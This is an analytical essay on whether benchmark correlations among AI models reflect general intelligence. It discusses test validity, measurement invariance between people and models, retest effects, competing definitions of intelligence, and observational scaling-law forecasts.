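Researchers could find out whether general ability develops during initial training by saving copies of a model at regular intervals and testing each copy on many abilities. If mutualism operates in AI models, an early lead in programming should predict faster gains in mathematics later, as vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning.

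Researchers could also train a second model in the same way but replace most of the code in its data with ordinary text. If learning to program helps a model learn mathematics, the second model should learn mathematics more slowly. If the two abilities rise together only because computation improves each of them separately, the second model should be about as good at mathematics as the first. AI models could provide a cleaner test of mutualism than people do, because nobody can raise the same child twice under controlled conditions.

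Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual ability, using questions that were not in their training data. If scores still correlated strongly with general capability, developers could hardly have produced the correlation by working on that ability directly. A suitable task is hard to choose because outsiders don't know what data developers use, so a task that looks strange to people may be familiar to a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which could make unusual abilities seem less correlated with the rest than they are.

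A low correlation on such a task wouldn't mean progress was about to stop. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to the number of tasks developers can train models to do, given enough data and computing power. But in a contingent world, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, and abilities would keep rising together only as long as developers could afford to work on all of them.

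## State the premise that links subscores to intelligence

Suppose researchers did find a single cause behind the abilities of AI models. We would still have to assume something more before calling that cause intelligence, or treating any one subscore as a guide to it. Written out in full, the inference has four steps:

1. Models' subscores correlate positively with one another.
2. Each subscore differs between models because the ability it is named after differs.
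3. Those abilities rise and fall together because they all depend on one general capacity.
4. That capacity is what "intelligence" means.

Positive correlations establish only that models with higher scores on one test tend to have higher scores on others. They are some evidence about abilities, since tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than tests of different ones, but a shared answer format can produce the same pattern. They can't show that the abilities depend on one capacity, because Thomson's overlapping elements, or developers working on many fields at once, would produce the same correlations. Whether such a capacity should be called "intelligence" depends on how the word is defined, which scores can't settle.

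Even if all four claims are true, a single subscore may be only a loose measure of intelligence. Suppose a score correlates at 0.8 with its ability, and the ability correlates at 0.7 with the general capacity. If nothing else connects them, the score correlates with the general capacity at $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, so the capacity accounts for 31% of the variance in the score. The average of ten such scores would correlate with the capacity at 0.91 because the parts specific to each test largely cancel, but averaging would not remove any other influence that all ten tests share.

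### The validity premise

The claim that a subscore differs because the ability differs is a claim about validity. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation between the scores and the attribute isn't enough. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but height is not a valid measure of vocabulary because differences in vocabulary don't cause differences in height.

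Nobody can observe an ability directly, so showing that it causes a test score takes indirect evidence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the classic approach, in which psychologists use a theory of the ability to predict what the test will and won't correlate with, then check both kinds of prediction. In an invented example, a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is. If the test measured academic ambition instead, it should correlate with career plans, but it doesn't. Results like these make an interpretation more credible but don't prove it.

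The thermometer is their example of how far this process can go. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then proved more regular than touch, and physicists eventually explained them with a theory of moving molecules. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would believe the test and ask what was interfering with the child's schoolwork. But nobody has identified the cause of *g*, so intelligence testing still has no equivalent of the molecular theory.

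### Evidence from school and work

In people, the best-known support for the premise is that IQ scores predict performance outside the test. *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* describes a meta-analysis in which intelligence correlated with school grades at 0.44, or 0.54 after correcting for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability.

The correlation with job performance is lower, and estimates of it have fallen. An influential 1998 estimate was 0.51, and a later reanalysis of twentieth-century data gave 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. At 0.22, cognitive ability accounts for about 5% of the variance in job performance.

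The correlation with grades is partly a result of how psychologists designed the tests. Binet and Théodore Simon built the first intelligence test to predict achievement at school, and Cronbach and Meehl note that psychologists would have discarded it if its scores had not matched teachers' judgments. The correlation with job performance is less open to this objection, though it is much weaker.

Neither correlation shows that intelligence causes the scores, since careful reading of instructions could improve both a child's IQ score and their grades. Interventions provide more direct evidence. Cronbach and Meehl cite a study by Porteus in which patients who had had brain surgery did worse on a maze test but not on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning.

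### Why the evidence doesn't carry over to models

All of this evidence comes from people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a human test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Test designers choose and calibrate their questions on a sample from a particular population, and the scores may not predict the same things in other populations.

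For example, a person who passes the bar exam has usually also learned not to invent court cases. GPT-4 passed the exam too, yet a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI. Whichever model produced those cases, passing the exam doesn't guarantee that a model has the same habits as a person who passes.

More correlations between benchmarks can't fill this gap. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose creators believe it measures general intelligence because the models that do well on it also do well on other benchmarks. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. All of the benchmarks might instead reflect the computing power and data that went into training. Sühr and colleagues therefore want evidence that connects a model's scores to established indicators of general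 intelligence in humans.

It isn't obvious what those indicators would be for a model, which has no school grades or supervisor. The nearest equivalent to job performance may be the economic benchmarks in Zhu's study. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in scores on those benchmarks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. This isn't comparable to the human figure of 0.22, because Zhu predicted benchmarks from other benchmarks, across old and new models that differ in ability much more than workers in one occupation do.

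Adding a new kind of test can also change how researchers interpret a general factor. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's invented examples, a psychologist finds a large factor in tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and general information, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block-design puzzle, with instructions given in mime, turns out to depend strongly on the same factor, so the psychologist has to revise that conclusion.

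Most of the benchmarks behind the general factor in language models consist of text, so skill with words could explain that factor too. The earlier comparison with visual pattern puzzles covered too few models to show whether it does.

### Measurement invariance

To compare a model's ability with a person's, we need to know how ability turns into a score in each of them. The usual measurement model is

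$$x = \alpha + \lambda A + e$$

or score = intercept + loading × ability + error. If we measure ability $A$ in human standard deviations from the human average, the intercept $\alpha$ is the expected score of a test-taker with average human ability. The loading $\lambda$ is the number of points that each further standard deviation adds.

Suppose the loading is 10 in both groups, but the intercept is 50 in people and 70 in models. Ignoring error, a score of 80 means an ability of $(80-50)/10 = +3$ in a person and $(80-70)/10 = +1$ in a model. The model would appear to be in the top 0.1% of people when its ability would place it in the top 16%. The last row of the table shows the case where the loading differs as well.

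| | Intercept | Loading | Ability at a score of 80 | Ability at a score of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | +3 | +4 |
| Models with a higher intercept | 70 | 10 | +1 | +2 |
| Models with a higher intercept and a lower loading | 70 | 5 | +2 | +4 |

Measurement invariance rules out both kinds of difference. Sühr and colleagues use the psychometrician William Meredith's definition, which requires people and models with the same ability to have the same distribution of scores. A weaker condition requires only equal loadings, so a ten-point difference in scores reflects the same difference in ability in both groups, but a score of 80 may reflect different levels of ability.

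Correlations can't reveal unequal intercepts, because the formula subtracts each group's average. A set of models could have the same correlations and loadings as people even if all their scores were too high for their abilities. If the excess varied from test to test, it would also make the models' abilities look more uneven than they are. For example, a person has to hold a string of digits in mind to repeat it, while a language model can refer back to the digits in its input. This may explain part of the gap between GPT-4o's Wechsler scores of 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning.

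Researchers can detect an intercept that is out of line with the others by comparing the groups' average scores on each test and checking whether a single difference in general ability could explain all the gaps. It couldn't for models A, B and C in the invented table, which averaged +2 in mathematics and −2 in visual reasoning, because no level of *g* would give a group of people those averages. Models this jagged by human standards therefore can't be scored on the human *g* scale, even if their own scores correlate perfectly. However, this check can't detect a problem if every intercept is too high in proportion to the test's loading, because the result would look exactly like higher general ability.

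The same problem can arise when we compare models. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over questions, a gain in law counts almost six times as much as an equal gain in chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on legal questions, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that this raises the model's general intelligence.

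### Practice can change what a test measures

A test can measure something different the second time, even when the same people take it. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, analysed the results of 941 candidates on a high-stakes test of cognitive ability. They found no measurement bias on the first attempt. On the retest, scores reflected *g* less and memory more, and they no longer predicted the outcome the test was meant to predict. The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux, in *Nonhuman Intelligence*, identifies that outcome as the candidates' grades over three years.

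An earlier study suggests that practice also raises the intercept. Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005), in *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, found that people scored half a standard deviation higher when they retook a cognitive test. People who earned a given score on their first attempt later performed better than those who earned it on a retake.

A test can remain useful after people practice it. In Schmiedek and colleagues' study, working-memory scores still correlated with reasoning after a hundred days of practice, though less strongly. But developers give models far more practice than any person gets, often on questions much like those in the benchmarks. That practice could change what the scores measure even if no benchmark question leaks into the training data.

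Cronbach and Meehl argue that a test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but is a poor one if coaching improves only the scores. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics problems improved both models at mathematics but often made one of them worse at other tasks. The higher mathematics scores may well reflect greater mathematical ability, but by Cronbach and Meehl's standard they are doubtful evidence of greater intelligence.

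### Attempts to test people and models together

Sühr and colleagues ran an invariance check, though on a personality test rather than an ability test. One item asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. When they gave GPT-4 the full questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance.

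The comparison is weak because all 100 sets of answers came from one model and differed only through random variation in its output. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those items out. They compared differences between people with fluctuations in one model, but Schmiedek and colleagues found that even in humans, differences between people and fluctuations within one person have different structures. A fairer check would use many different models. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

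Cremieux had the same problem with a reasoning test. In the human data, a single factor fitted the results of 26 visual pattern puzzles very well. Cremieux described the puzzles in words to Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 AI model, and collected fifty sets of answers. The sets were almost identical, so they varied too little for Cremieux to fit the single-factor model. The results therefore don't show whether the puzzles measure the same thing in AI models as in people.

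A second comparison was more informative because it didn't depend on differences among the fifty attempts. Cremieux calculated how often people and Claude solved each puzzle. Groups of people with different amounts of training found the same puzzles hard, but Claude's success rates were essentially unrelated to theirs. To check whether the verbal descriptions were responsible, Cremieux gave the questions to 36 volunteers. Their results resembled those of the other people and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's.

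This suggests that Claude solved the puzzles differently from people. But with only 26 puzzles, the true correlation could be from about −0.45 to +0.32, and one model from 2024 is a poor guide to models from late 2026. A stronger study would give many more questions to many models and people, and compare which questions each group found hard.

Cremieux also describes research in which a standard model of human intelligence roughly fit chimpanzees' scores on a primate test battery. But Cremieux cautions that abilities might be correlated in other species for different reasons than in people.

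### What should count as intelligence

Even if a test worked the same way in people and models, the concept it measures might not mean the same thing for both. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes this as the problem of construct equivalence. Whether intelligence means the same thing for a model as for a person depends on which definition we choose.

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. They call success on familiar tasks achievement or expertise. A proper intelligence test should be new to the test-taker, who ideally wouldn't know what type of question to expect. Given how developers train and test models, they concluded that AI had shown much more evidence of achievement than of intelligence. Gignac also co-wrote the study that found a positive manifold in 591 models, so one can accept the correlations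 and still doubt that the scores measure intelligence.

In people, achievement is a fairly good guide to intelligence, partly because children in the same school system study much the same material. Models differ far more in what they are trained on, so a higher score could mean that a model learned better or that it had more relevant data.

The general definition of intelligence and the stricter standard for tests can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Patel expected rapid progress partly because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The goal was novel, since the training data could not have contained the solution. But the type of task was familiar because the developers had trained models extensively on mathematics. The result is therefore evidence of intelligence under the general definition, but it could still count as expertise under the stricter standard.

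In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalize. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill is only the output of this process, and a developer can produce it with enough training data.

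By Chollet's definition, benchmark scores alone can't rank models by intelligence. If one model needed ten times as much relevant experience as another to reach the same score, it would be less intelligent, other things being equal. A general factor that rises with model size or training data could reflect the resources developers put into training rather than how efficiently their models learned.

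Critics accept part of this view. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that intelligence is only efficiency at acquiring skills but agrees that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is one of many components of human intelligence. They also prefer to ask whether a task is new to the system, because it can be hard to tell how far a system has generalized.

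Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop intelligence from AI evaluation altogether. They want to measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from some environment:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$, and $Q$ is the distribution of tasks. The formula doesn't assume that any hidden capacity produces the performance, or that a fixed set of tasks represents intelligence.

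Part of their case is that scores on supposed intelligence tests don't predict how useful a model is. Models that did better on the ARC puzzles were not necessarily preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. This is weak evidence, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. As with the jaggedness index, the result also depends on who chooses the tasks.

They also propose a second measure, based on how a model's success varies with the difficulty $h$ of the tasks. If $\psi(h)$ is its success rate at each difficulty and $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty weighted by that rate, the measure is

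$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

A higher $\Gamma$ is supposed to mean greater generality, but the measure can't be used to compare models with different levels of ability. For a model that solves every task up to difficulty $H$ and none beyond it, $S^2 = H^3/12$. If such a model could handle tasks twice as difficult, its $\Gamma$ would therefore be about 2.8 times lower, although it could do everything the weaker model can and more.

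### Forecasts that don't depend on a definition

Subscores that predict how models will do on new tasks are useful even if they don't measure intelligence. Similarly, Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about.

The forecasts by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, described earlier, are a good example. Using the first three components of a model's benchmark results, $S_1$ to $S_3$, they predicted its score on another task as

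$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They estimated $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ from weaker models and then extrapolated to stronger ones. This can work even when an ability seems to appear suddenly. If weak models score only slightly above chance, the small differences between them can still indicate where the steep part of the curve begins.

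The researchers tested the method on four tasks of this kind: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The predictions for stronger models were accurate on all four. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers removed a mathematics benchmark from the predictors so that the forecast would not be trivial.

They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, using only models that scored much lower. Programming ability was especially important in these predictions. This part of the evidence is limited because they held out only the best one or two models on each of the two agent benchmarks.

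A later test made it less likely that they had chosen a method to suit results they already knew. They published their formulas in May 2024, then compared the predictions with the scores of 20 models released over the next few months. The predictions still worked, including for Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than the models they had used to fit the curves.

Forecasts like these need two things that a theory of intelligence might partly replace. The first is a stable relationship between the benchmarks and the task. In the 2007 retesting study, practice destroyed such a relationship, and developers who start training for a benchmark could do the same.

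The other is data on the task itself, at least from weaker models. Cronbach and Meehl point out that counsellors often have to predict how someone will behave in a situation for which no correlation with the test is available, so they have to rely on what they think the test measures. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In fields where nobody has tested models, there is no curve to extrapolate, so this forecast likewise depends on why models succeed in the fields where they have been tested.
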